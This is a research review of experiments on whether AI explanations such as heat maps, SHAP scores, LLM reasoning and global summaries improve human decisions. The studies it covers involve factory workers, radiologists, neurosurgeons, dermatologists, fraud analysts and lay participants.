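| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heat map | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heat map |
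|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Both gains in balanced accuracy were statistically significant, and neither group took longer with the heat map. In the factory, 73.1% of the workers who had the heat map did better than the AI alone.

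With the heat map, factory workers got better at both overruling the AI when it was wrong and accepting its advice when it was right, but most of the gain came from accepting good advice. The AI's published performance figures imply that it misjudged about five of the 200 images, so better overruling could correct only a few decisions. Workers missed about five of the 28 defective boards on average when they saw only the AI's score, compared with about two when they had the heat map. The AI itself missed two.

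The radiologists' results resemble the invented example. With a heat map, they followed correct predictions more often but also overruled fewer wrong ones. Senoner and colleagues credit the improvement to experts both following the AI when it was right and overruling it when it was wrong, but their radiology figures support only the first part. The AI was right on about 45 of the 50 X-rays, so the extra trust helped overall. The benefit was fewer false alarms. Radiologists correctly cleared about 77% of healthy X-rays with the heat map, up from about 68% without it.

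These are still the results a hospital or factory would care about, and the study's design makes causes other than the heat maps unlikely. However, 14% of the images contained a defect or lesion, which is more than these experts normally see.

### Neurosurgeons and online workers

Another test with medical experts found almost no benefit from explanations. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons, most of them still in training, to read 25 brain scans each and say whether the tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower-grade glioma.

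For every scan, the doctors first answered on their own. They could then change their answer after seeing the AI's prediction, and again after seeing a saliency map. Their average accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map as well. The first increase was significant (p = 0.002) and the second was not (p = 0.35). Over 25 scans, each doctor got about 1.3 more answers right with the prediction, and about 0.2 more after adding the map.

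Comparing only the first and last figures shows a gain of 6 percentage points from the AI and its explanation together. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies with clinicians, presents the study this way in one part. It reports that 23 of the 34 studies that explicitly measured decisions found a positive effect, and gives the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example. A count that includes such comparisons cannot show how often explanations improve decisions beyond the AI's prediction alone.

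Ud Din and colleagues are much less positive about heat maps when they discuss the more rigorous studies. They cite a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, in which more detailed explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy compared with the simplest AI advice. They also describe a trial during routine emergency department work, in which 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses after seeing an AI's prediction and heat map. That trial did not test the heat map separately from the prediction, but it shows that an explanation can't help if the physician ignores the advice altogether.

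Jin and colleagues compared 16 methods for producing the map and chose the one that most accurately reflected the model's decision process. They attribute the null result to the fact that the map did not give reasons or describe clinical features, so it gave doctors little help in telling wrong predictions from right ones. The doctors changed their answers only when they disagreed with the AI, and their decisions moved closer to the AI's. With the prediction alone, they had already almost matched the AI's accuracy of 88%.

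In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) tested lay people on two other tasks. Each of 300 online workers judged either whether people had high incomes or whether defendants would reoffend within two years. One group had no AI, another saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an if-then rule from Anchors to explain it. Each person decided 50 cases and learned after each one whether they were right.

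On the income task, both groups with an AI did better than the group without one, but adding the rule to the prediction made no significant difference (p = 0.28). On reoffending, neither form of help improved accuracy significantly. The AI was right about 84% of the time on incomes but only 69% on reoffending, where people without help already scored 63.7%, so its predictions could help less there.

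The best predictor of a person's accuracy was how accurate the AI was on the cases they saw. People followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, but the rules did not significantly improve this. Only 14 of the 200 people with an AI outperformed it, and 10 of those had seen no explanation. With 50 people per group for each task, the experiment could have missed an effect as small as Haag's average, but it showed no sign of a gain like the one in the factory.

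### Explanations written by a language model

A language model can give its reasons in words, which might provide what the neurosurgeons' map lacked. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to four groups. All diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan, and typed their own answers. One group worked without AI. The other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

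| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 65% | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

The accuracy of the ranked list refers to its first entry, and the last column covers cases in which GPT-4's explanation was also wrong.

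Radiologists shown a language model's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning scored 7.2 points higher (0.3 to 14.2) than those shown the diagnosis only. Some of this advantage may have come from better advice, because the two groups did not see the same predictions. Asking a language model to reason in steps can change its answer, and here the model got 16 of 20 diagnoses right with the reasoning and 15 without it.

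Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways, with conflicting results. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still did better. When they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, accuracy was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the diagnosis only, 95.8% with the ranked list and 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning no longer had a significant effect. They note that this restriction drops the cases where AI support mattered most. But it also comes closest to holding the prediction constant, which is necessary to test the explanation.

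The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians notice errors. Radiologists followed far fewer wrong diagnoses with the reasoning than with the ranked list, but they followed wrong ones at practically the same rate, about 30%, with the diagnosis alone. The quality of the reasoning also seems to have mattered little. When the diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94.0% if it was not.

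The ranked list may have done badly because five named options look complete, which discourages doctors from considering a sixth. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that this format could suit a more accurate model. That fits the formula, since a convincing format does less harm when the model makes fewer errors. The formula is only a rough guide here because a radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis can still enter another wrong one.

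### Fraud analysts

Two application-grounded tests have evaluated the same explanation methods in fraud review. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) set out to compare fraud analysts who saw only the transaction data with analysts who also saw a model's score or an explanation. The researchers could not modify the model, which was already in use, so they tested post-hoc methods, which explain a model after it has been trained.

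*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) retested the same methods in the same setting, using an experiment that more closely resembled real deployment. The explanations did not improve the analysts' performance, and the three methods performed similarly. The paper reports "vastly different conclusions" from those of the earlier study.

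One recommendation from the later test is to choose measures that reflect the business's goals. An accuracy score counts blocking a small honest purchase and approving a large fraudulent one as one error each, but the two errors do not cost the same. A method could therefore look better or worse depending on which measure the researchers use.

The later paper also suggests that fraud review may be a poor setting for feature attribution. The system handles the clear cases automatically, so the analysts mainly see transactions the model is unsure about. A model may be very accurate overall but much less accurate on these cases. In the formula, a is the accuracy on the cases analysts see, and if it is low, an explanation that only makes the model more persuasive will help little or do harm. The analysts nevertheless reported high confidence when they saw explanations.

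### Why the results differ

Whether the user can check the explanation seems to matter a great deal. A factory worker can compare the highlighted spot with the picture of a faultless board and see whether a component is missing. A user cannot check a rule that links someone's education to a high income in the same way, because the user cannot look up what that person earns. The neurosurgeons could partly check their map. They could inspect the region it highlighted, but it did not show what about that region pointed to one grade or the other. Haag makes a related suggestion, based on a theory that people perform better when the form of the information fits the task.

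The studies also differ in how much accuracy people lose by ignoring the AI. With only a score, the factory workers' balanced accuracy was 7 points below the AI's own, so an explanation could help them just by making them trust it more. The neurosurgeons were already within a point of their AI. To do much better, they would have had to catch its errors, and the map was poorly suited to that. But room for improvement doesn't guarantee that an explanation will help. Most of Alufaisan and colleagues' participants also did worse than the AI, and the rules did not close the gap.

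When people see the explanation may also matter. Senoner and colleagues showed the heat map with the score, before people had made a decision, while Jin and colleagues showed it after each doctor had already answered twice. The second study therefore measures what a map adds to a nearly settled judgement, and the same map might have had more influence at the start. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which advice helped more when doctors received it before forming their own hypothesis.

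Feedback may also affect whether explanations help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI. It compared each human–AI pair with whichever of the two did better alone, so a negative value means the pair did worse. When people received explanations but no feedback on whether their decisions were right, the standardised difference was −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11). When they received both explanations and feedback, it was 0.30, although the interval was wide (−0.18 to 0.48).

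Feedback could plausibly make explanations more useful, because people who see the outcomes can learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. But Alufaisan and colleagues gave feedback after every decision and still found no significant improvement from explanations. Only 10 of the 74 studies had any condition with feedback, and those studies may also differ from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues recommend an experiment that varies only the feedback, which none of these studies did.

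## When does a global explanation help, and when a local one?

Most studies of AI-assisted decisions test local explanations, because each user has one case to decide. Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesized that local explanations suit single decisions and that global ones suit science and bias detection, but they left this for others to test.

Testing it means separating the scope of the question from the scope of the explanation. A question is local if it concerns one output, and global if it concerns how the model behaves in general. People can meet either kind of explanation with either kind of question:

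| | Local explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Local question | An applicant asks why the bank refused a loan, and learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. | A patient asks why a model rates them as high-risk, and receives the model's full list of rules. |
| Global question | A lender studies the explanations of 16 predictions to work out how a model rates loans. | An auditor reads a list of a model's weights to see whether race counts. |

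If the hypothesis is right, local explanations should do better in the first row and global ones in the second. The same four combinations arise with language models, where an auditor may ask why a model gave one strange answer or whether it has a hidden pattern of behavior.

### Questions about one output

In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether an image classifier would label each of 40 pictures as a zebra. Everyone received basic facts about the classifier, including examples of its training pictures. The first group received nothing more. The second also saw a global explanation, which showed how strongly concepts such as "striped" and "horse shape" influence the zebra prediction in general. The third saw the global explanation and the concepts' scores for each picture.

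| Group | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 27 | 0.69 |
| Global explanation | 28 | 0.65 |
| Global and local explanations | 23 | 0.82 |

The drop to 0.65 is weak evidence of harm (p = 0.03, before correction for multiple comparisons). The rise to 0.82 was significant even after correction, but no participants saw the local scores alone, so the two explanations may have worked only in combination. Some participants said they weighted the local scores by the global ones, so that a positive score for "animal" counted for more than a negative score for "colour".

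The local scores may also have given away some of the answers. Each score measures how much a concept contributed to the predicted probability of "zebra" for that picture, so scores near zero for every concept suggest that the classifier did not predict "zebra". This happened with a picture of a cross between a zebra and a donkey. Some participants, though, wondered whether they could read zero scores as a "no". Hase and Bansal avoid giving away answers by using separate examples for study and testing.

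Schrouff and colleagues call the task inherently local, and many of the pictures were borderline cases. Someone who knows that stripes generally matter cannot predict from that alone how the classifier will label a half-striped donkey. The result therefore fits the hypothesis, but it is little evidence of whether the global explanation would help with a global question.

A fairness experiment compared the two scopes more directly. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, showed 160 crowd workers the predictions of a model that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Each worker judged six defendants and rated the fairness of each prediction from 1 to 7, with one of four styles of explanation:

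- Influence (global): the weight the model gives each feature, as a string of plus or minus signs.
- Demographic (global): for each feature value, the share of matching people in the training data who had the predicted outcome.
- Sensitivity (local): the changes to this defendant that would reverse the prediction.
- Case-based (local): how often identical people in the training data had the predicted outcome, or the most similar person if there were none.

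For some of the defendants, changing their race would have reversed the prediction. Race had a fairly small weight in the model, so this happened only in borderline cases, where the model's average confidence was only about 50%. A worker with a global explanation saw that weight but had to work out that this particular defendant was close enough to the boundary for it to matter. The sensitivity explanation showed directly that changing the defendant's race would have reversed the prediction.

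Workers rated these predictions as less fair than the others, and the gap was wider with local explanations. The gap differed significantly between the sensitivity and influence styles (p = 0.02). Two other comparisons between a local and a global style showed the same pattern but were not significant (p = 0.07 for both). But about a third of workers considered it fair or neutral to use race, and learning that race had decided the case did not make the prediction seem less fair to them.

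The experts in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under the EU's data protection law, also tended to prefer local explanations. Some found global SHAP scores completely unhelpful for understanding a decision, while most found local SHAP scores helpful to some degree.

### What people prefer and what they understand

Those experts reported their impressions, which may not match what they understood. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) measured both impressions and understanding. They predicted heart disease with decision trees, which classify each patient through a series of questions. The local explanation gave the rule that led to a patient's high-risk prediction. The global explanation listed every rule that leads to a high-risk prediction and stated which one applied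 to the patient.

The analysis covered 49 online participants, who each saw both kinds of explanation for smaller and larger trees. They rated how well they understood the model and marked the features that they thought it used. Both measures run from 0 to 1:

| | Local, smaller tree | Local, larger tree | Global, smaller tree | Global, larger tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated understanding | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
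| Error in marking features | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

Participants made significantly more errors with global explanations than with local ones, although their average ratings of the two did not differ significantly. When the researchers grouped participants by their responses, 11 strongly preferred local explanations, and 16 strongly preferred global ones but criticised the wording. The other 22 had milder preferences and rated the global explanations highest. All three groups made more errors with global explanations.

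The error figures probably exaggerate the difference. After a local explanation, the correct answer was the set of features in one rule, but after a global explanation it was every feature in the tree. Someone who read the global explanation and marked only the features in the patient's own rule would have understood the decision but still lost points. Most errors involved confusing several measures of cholesterol, and a longer list of features gives more chances to confuse them.

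Participants rated whether they understood how the model would behave for another patient. That is a global question, which a full set of rules should help answer. But participants didn't have to predict the result for another patient, so the study can't show whether those who preferred global explanations were right to do so.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), a more recent comparison, also relies on ratings. Its 128 participants saw charts from several explanation methods, with and without a language model's description of the chart. The descriptions raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and the gain did not differ between local and global explanations. This result does not show which kind of chart people understand better.

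### Questions about the whole model

People often have to infer how a model works overall from local explanations, because those are what the software gives them. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people do this. Participants acted as private lenders and saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with a predicted risk of default and the SHAP score of every feature the model used. They could load more requests or invent one and see its prediction.

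They then predicted the model's output for new requests. Six of the eight questions had five possible answers and two had three, so guessing would average about 1.9 correct answers. The 40 people who worked with a moderator averaged 2.85, and the 107 who worked alone online averaged 2.66. The online group rated their understanding at 4.75 out of 7 after exploring the explanations, then lowered it to 3.64 after seeing their test results.

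In the moderated sessions, one participant concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk and overlooked the influence of another feature. Others assumed that a feature's effect would steadily rise or fall, and called the model illogical when it didn't. The low test scores show that people can study local explanations at some length and still predict the model poorly. They don't establish that the SHAP scores were useless, because no comparison group took the test without explanations or with a global one.

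Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found something similar with images in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. People learned from saliency maps about some of the image features a network responds to, but the maps gave them very limited help in predicting its output for new images.

*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) reports preliminary results comparing global with local explanations, a comparison that Chromik and colleagues lacked. People who saw how the whole model worked were much better at generalising to other cases than people who saw local explanations. Counterfactuals made people significantly worse at generalising, perhaps because they drew attention to the few features a person could change. They did help people see how to obtain a different outcome, which is their purpose, but the global explanation helped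 with both tasks.

The findings so far support the hypothesis, but an experiment with game-playing agents provides evidence against it. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports results from 127 people who studied agents driving on a motorway and 159 who studied agents playing Pac-Man. Each agent had learned by trial and error to pursue several kinds of reward, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane. Participants had to work out which rewards an agent gave the most weight to, which is a global question.

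The global explanation was a set of video clips showing the most important moments in an agent's behaviour. A comparison group saw clips of randomly chosen moments. Two other groups saw still images of the same important or random moments. Each image came with a local explanation, a bar chart showing how much of each reward the agent expected at that moment.

The bar charts significantly improved people's answers in both games, whether the moments shown were important or random. Choosing important moments helped only in Pac-Man, and only without charts. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw only videos identified the agent's priority 18% to 26% of the time, compared with 44% to 55% for people who saw charts.

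An earlier study combined the same kind of video summary with saliency maps, and the maps contributed little. Both the maps and the bar charts are local, so scope cannot explain why the charts helped more. The charts showed what people had to find out, which was how much the agent valued each reward. A saliency map shows where an agent is looking, but people have to guess why. LIME beat SHAP on the furniture question for much the same reason.

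A few bar charts were enough when 16 loans were not, probably because an agent's priorities look similar from one moment to the next, so a few charts are a fair sample. In the loan model, the effect of one feature could depend on the others, so a pattern in one group of requests might not hold in the next.

### Detecting bias in the whole model

The hypothesis includes bias detection as a use for global explanations, and Dodge and colleagues tested this too. Half of their workers saw predictions from a model trained on the original, racially biased data. The other half saw predictions from a model trained on the same data after the researchers had adjusted it to reduce the bias. Workers rated the second model as fairer, so they noticed the difference, but the statistical results do not show that the global styles made it easier to notice.

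Global explanations also raised the fairness ratings given by people who already trusted machine learning with such decisions. This could be a problem in an audit, where the aim is to find faults. By contrast, *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) studied non-experts who saw local explanations of biased models, and found that participants with better comprehension tended to have less trust. That study did not include global explanations, so it does not show which kind is better for finding bias.

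### Showing both

Giving people both kinds of explanation would avoid having to choose between them. Radensky, Downey and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, using a system that recommends computer science papers. The local explanation listed two to four terms behind each recommendation, and the global one listed the 80 terms most related to the whole feed. Half of the 30 researchers in the study tried each explanation separately, and the other half had both together.

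People with both global and local explanations were more confident that they could explain how the system should improve than people with only the global one (p = 0.015) or only the local one (p = 0.030). Neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the study did not measure whether people's suggestions were good. A second, more controlled study with 30 researchers found no significant difference in confidence.

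The second study also asked people to spot irrelevant recommendations and to identify a relevant paper the system would rank too low. The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. On one of the two topics, misinformation on social media, people were slower to spot irrelevant papers with both explanations than with either alone. They identified the low-ranked paper faster with the global explanation alone than with both. The system had focused too narrowly on coronavirus, and the global list made this easy to see. In everyday use, people never see the papers a system leaves out, so they have no local explanation of them to read. However, the timing results come from seven or eight people per condition, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

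*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) finds the same disagreement across user studies. Adding a global explanation improved understanding or stopped people from trusting the model too much in some studies, but only added to the workload in others. The survey suggests that global explanations help when people judge predictions from tables of data, such as whether someone will reoffend, but add little when people can check the prediction against a text in front of them.

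### What gets lost when local explanations are combined

Many global explanations are summaries of local ones. A partial dependence plot, for example, shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. The software computes a curve for each person in the data and then averages them.

Averaging can hide an input's effect, as in the model f = x₁ × x₂, where each input is +1 or −1 and all four combinations are equally common. A simple local explanation for x₁ is the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as x₁ increases. Here it equals x₂.

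| x₁ | x₂ | Output | Gradient for x₁ | Absolute gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | 1 |

x₁ always matters, because changing its sign changes the sign of the output. But its average gradient is 0, which makes it look irrelevant. Its average absolute gradient is 1, which makes it look important. SHAP scores for x₁ also average to 0, because they are +0.5 in half the cases and −0.5 in the other half. Their average absolute value is 0.5.

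Ignoring the signs isn't a complete solution, as a comparison with two simpler models shows:

| Model | Average gradient for x₁ | Average absolute gradient for x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| f = x₁ × x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| f = x₂ | 0 | 0 |

Telling the three models apart takes both averages, because the signed average makes the product look like a model that doesn't use x₁, while the average of absolute values makes it look like a model in which raising x₁ always raises the output.

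Suppose that x₁ is an applicant's sex and x₂ is the bank branch. The model favours women at one branch and men at the other, so an auditor who looks only at the signed average will find no bias. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) reports a similar case in data on reoffending, where local explanations could reveal a bias that the global average hid.

Averaging can also make an unimportant concept look important. The TCAV score ignores how much a concept raises the output, so a concept that raises it slightly for every picture gets a perfect score. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones, regardless of colour, and TCAV still rated colour as significant in two of the three layers. For a classifier that recognises basketball pictures, TCAV gave scores of 0.91 for race and 0.85 for gender. With a measure that accounts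 for the size of the effect, neither was distinguishable from chance, although Schrouff and colleagues caution that this does not prove the classifier is unbiased.

One remedy is to divide the data into regions and explain each separately. If we split the small model's inputs by x₂, the gradient for x₁ is +1 throughout one half and −1 throughout the other, so each half's average is correct for every input in it. *REPID* (2022) searches for such splits automatically. *Effector* (2024) also measures how much individual effects differ from each average curve, so users can tell when a split is worthwhile. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) instead groups cases with similar feature scores and reports the share of cases in each group.

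Splitting into regions can also reduce some disagreements between methods. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that global methods can rank the same features differently because they handle interactions and related features differently, and that their rankings agree more within well-chosen regions. But splitting doesn't correct local scores that are already wrong. *Regional Explanations* (2026) finds that LIME and SHAP can misidentify the features that matter locally, even when the features are independent and the scores are calculated exactly. It therefore measures how much a model's error grows within a region when a feature is removed.

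Another option is to show all the local explanations without averaging them. In Chen, Johnson and colleagues' experiment on Mechanical Turk, plots of individual scores helped workers find the missing-value bug, which a single average for each feature would have hidden. But such plots take more effort to read, and Truss and colleagues cite research in which users misread complex charts or drew overly general conclusions from them.

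### How far the hypothesis has been tested

A full test would try local and global explanations on both local and global questions, with the same model and similar users. The questions would have known answers, the two types of explanation would contain the same kind of information, and some people would get no explanation. None of these studies does all of this. Dodge and colleagues came closest, testing local and global explanations on two kinds of unfairness, but they measured how fair people thought the predictions were, and their explanations differed in content as well as scope.

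The claim that local explanations suit questions about single decisions has modest support. The claim about bias has less support, because the global styles showed no clear advantage in the one experiment that tested them on model-wide bias, and a global average can hide a bias or suggest one that isn't there. These experiments didn't test the claim about science, since none of them involved a scientist trying to learn about the world, such as how galaxies form, from a model's explanation.

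## How does the user's expertise change the value of an explanation?

A reader has to know enough to use an explanation, whether it covers one output or a whole model. For example, if a heat map on a chest X-ray highlights an area outside the lungs, a radiologist can see that this area is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. A data scientist might miss this, but might know that the method behind the map often misrepresents the model. Someone who has used the software every day for a year knows what the map's colours mean, which new users may not find obvious.

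Expertise can therefore mean knowledge of the domain, knowledge of machine learning or experience with the tool, and people often have one without the others. Users also differ in what they need to do:

| User | Typical task | What they usually know | What they often lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person, such as a rejected loan applicant | Contest a decision or obtain a different one | Their own circumstances | Knowledge of lending, machine learning and the tool |
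| Decision-maker, such as a doctor | Accept or overrule a prediction | The domain | Knowledge of machine learning |
| Developer | Find faults in the data or the model | Machine learning | Knowledge of the domain |
| Auditor (a person or an AI agent) | Find bias or hidden behaviour | Varies | Knowledge of how the developer built the model |

Studies often measure only one kind of expertise, and their definitions of an expert differ. One medical experiment below treats clinicians with four years' experience as senior, while another has a separate category for those with more than ten.

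### Two opposed predictions

Novices might gain more from explanations than experts do, because an explanation can point out details that an expert would have noticed anyway. But experts might gain more because they can tell a good explanation from a bad one, and so know when to overrule the AI.

Both effects can occur at once, as the earlier formula for two-option decisions shows. Suppose an explanation mainly makes novices more trusting. They follow 92% of correct predictions, up from 80%, but overrule only 25% of wrong ones, down from 30%. Experts follow 94% of correct predictions, up from 92%. The explanation also helps them spot some of the AI's mistakes, so they overrule 75% of wrong predictions, up from 60%.

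| | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 70.0% → 78.6% | 55.0% → 58.5% |
| Experts | 85.6% → 90.2% | 76.0% → 84.5% |

With the more accurate AI, novices gain 8.6 points and experts 4.6. With the less accurate one, novices gain 3.5 and experts 8.5. The two groups gain equally when the AI is right two-thirds of the time. An experiment with a single model could therefore support either prediction, depending on the model's accuracy.

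### Familiar and unfamiliar images

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, varied domain knowledge without recruiting specialists. They asked 96 native English speakers to judge a neural network's classifications of handwritten digits. Half of the images showed familiar digits and half showed the numerals of Kannada, an Indian language. As an explanation, each image came with three similar ones from the network's training data. The network classified 12 of the 21 images in each script correctly.

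| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications that people recognised as correct | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong classifications that people recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |

These percentages leave out neutral ratings. With Kannada, people accepted more than half of the network's errors, even though they had seen a standard picture of each numeral beforehand. A similar example is only useful to someone who knows which differences matter. English speakers know that a 2 can have a loop at the bottom, but they cannot tell whether an extra stroke turns one Kannada numeral into another. They still rated the explanations for Kannada errors 3.71 out of 5 for helpfulness on average.

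Everyone in the experiment saw explanations, so its results show how familiarity affects the whole task, not how it affects the uplift from explanations. Ford and Keane conclude that the explanations did not help people spot errors in the unfamiliar script, but the experiment had no baseline without explanations to test this. They also describe an earlier experiment that did have one, using only familiar digits. In that experiment, example-based explanations made people rate the network's errors as less wrong, even though they knew the digits well and still recognised the errors.

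A study by Morrison and colleagues, summarised in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), comes closer to testing whether experts resist bad explanations. People identified birds with an AI's help and received either correct explanations or deliberately wrong or misleading ones. The incorrect explanations lowered accuracy, particularly among non-experts. This supports the part of the second prediction that says experts lose less from bad explanations, but they may not gain more from good ones. In a related experiment on architectural styles, incorrect written explanations also left people worse at the task when they later worked alone. This is especially worrying for novices, who may be using the AI partly to learn.

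In *Making a Bird AI Expert Work for You and Me* (2021), people who had failed to match a bird to its species tried again with a visual guide derived from an AI model. Three groups with different levels of skill corrected 52.6%, 52.9% and 54.9% of their failures. The benefit looks about equal when measured this way, but much larger for novices when measured by the number of right answers added, because novices have more failures to correct. For example, if a novice gets 60 birds in 100 wrong and an experienced birdwatcher gets 20 wrong, correcting half adds 30 right answers for the novice and 10 for the birdwatcher.

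### What experts look for in an explanation

An explanation can be bad because it gives a reason that makes no sense in the domain or because it misdescribes the model. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) tested which of these flaws affects people's trust.

The study recruited 22 computer science students and 22 doctors, and varied which group had the relevant knowledge across three tasks. For the first, only the students were taught to tell male from female monarch butterflies. For the second, both groups were taught to tell monarchs from viceroys, a similar species. The third task was to distinguish pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Neither group was taught this, so the doctors were the experts.

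Participants saw a highlighted image and a faithfulness score, and said whether they would recommend the model. The researchers invented the models and explanations so they could separately vary whether the highlighted area was the one an expert would look at and whether the faithfulness score was very high or very low. They converted the answers to a trust scale from −2 to 2. The table shows how much average trust rose when either the highlighted area or the score improved and the other stayed the same.

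| Task and group | Sensible area, high faithfulness | Sensible area, low faithfulness | High faithfulness, sensible area | High faithfulness, irrelevant area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly sex, students (experts) | +1.50 | +1.05 | +0.50 | +0.05 |
| Butterfly sex, doctors (lay people) | −0.10 | +0.25 | +0.45 | +0.80 |
| X-rays, doctors (experts) | +1.81 | +1.11 | +0.82 | +0.11 |
| X-rays, students (lay people) | +0.23 | 0.00 | +0.32 | +0.09 |

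In each column heading, the part before the comma is what improved. Experts, whether doctors or newly taught students, trusted a model much more when its explanation highlighted a sensible area. Han and colleagues conclude that lay people rely on faithfulness instead, but the evidence for this is weaker because only the +0.80 was statistically significant for lay people, and the students' trust hardly changed with either property of the X-ray explanations.

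When an explanation is faithful, experts have good reason to care about the highlighted area, because an irrelevant area suggests that the model relies on the wrong thing. When the explanation is unfaithful, the area reveals very little about the model. Experts gave it less weight in that case, but it still changed their trust by more than a point. Domain knowledge helped them recognise medically unsound explanations but did not make them disregard unfaithful ones. Real explanations seldom come with a simple faithfulness score, so this mistake may be even easier to make in practice. The study measured trust, not accuracy, so it does not show how many wrong decisions would follow.

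### Doctors with different levels of experience

Medicine offers the most evidence on expertise, but much of it concerns AI assistance as a whole. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 participants. Nine found that AI assistance improved performance by a similar amount for experts and non-experts, six found a larger improvement for non-experts, and two found a larger one for experts.

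These counts can't show which group gains more from explanations, because the benefit may come from the AI's prediction, which accounts for most of it on average. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the benefit depends on how good the clinician is compared with the AI. Experts tend to trust AI less, so they reject some correct advice as well as some wrong advice. A clinician who outperforms the AI has little to gain by following it more often.

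Only a few of the 45 studies looked at expertise and explanations together. In a chest X-ray study with 220 participants, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain. This fits the prediction that experts benefit most when the AI is likely to be wrong. But in a neurology study, the experts who found the explanations useful performed worse.

The most direct test is *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). In this experiment, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 magnified images of skin, half of melanomas and half of harmless moles. They first diagnosed the images with only the AI's predictions, then diagnosed the same images again with the predictions and an explanation. The explanation marked the relevant part of the skin and described it in terms dermatologists use.

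The dermatologists' average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), a gain of less than half a correctly diagnosed image each. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, declined for 20 and stayed the same for 22. They had all seen the images before, so some of the gain may come from seeing them again, although Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen.

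The gain had almost no correlation with years of experience (−0.08, p = 0.55, among 61 dermatologists). This is evidence against a strong relationship in either direction, but the study could have missed a moderate one because the scores are noisy. With 16 images, a single changed answer moves a dermatologist's score by more than six points, so chance alone could produce many of the individual gains and losses.

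An earlier melanoma study with some of the same researchers found that more expert dermatologists gained more from explanations. It measured expertise by how regularly they used dermoscopy, the technique that produces these images, and whether they did research on it, while the 2025 study counted years as a dermatologist. Chanda and colleagues think this may explain the different results, which is plausible because someone can practise dermatology for 20 years and seldom use a dermatoscope.

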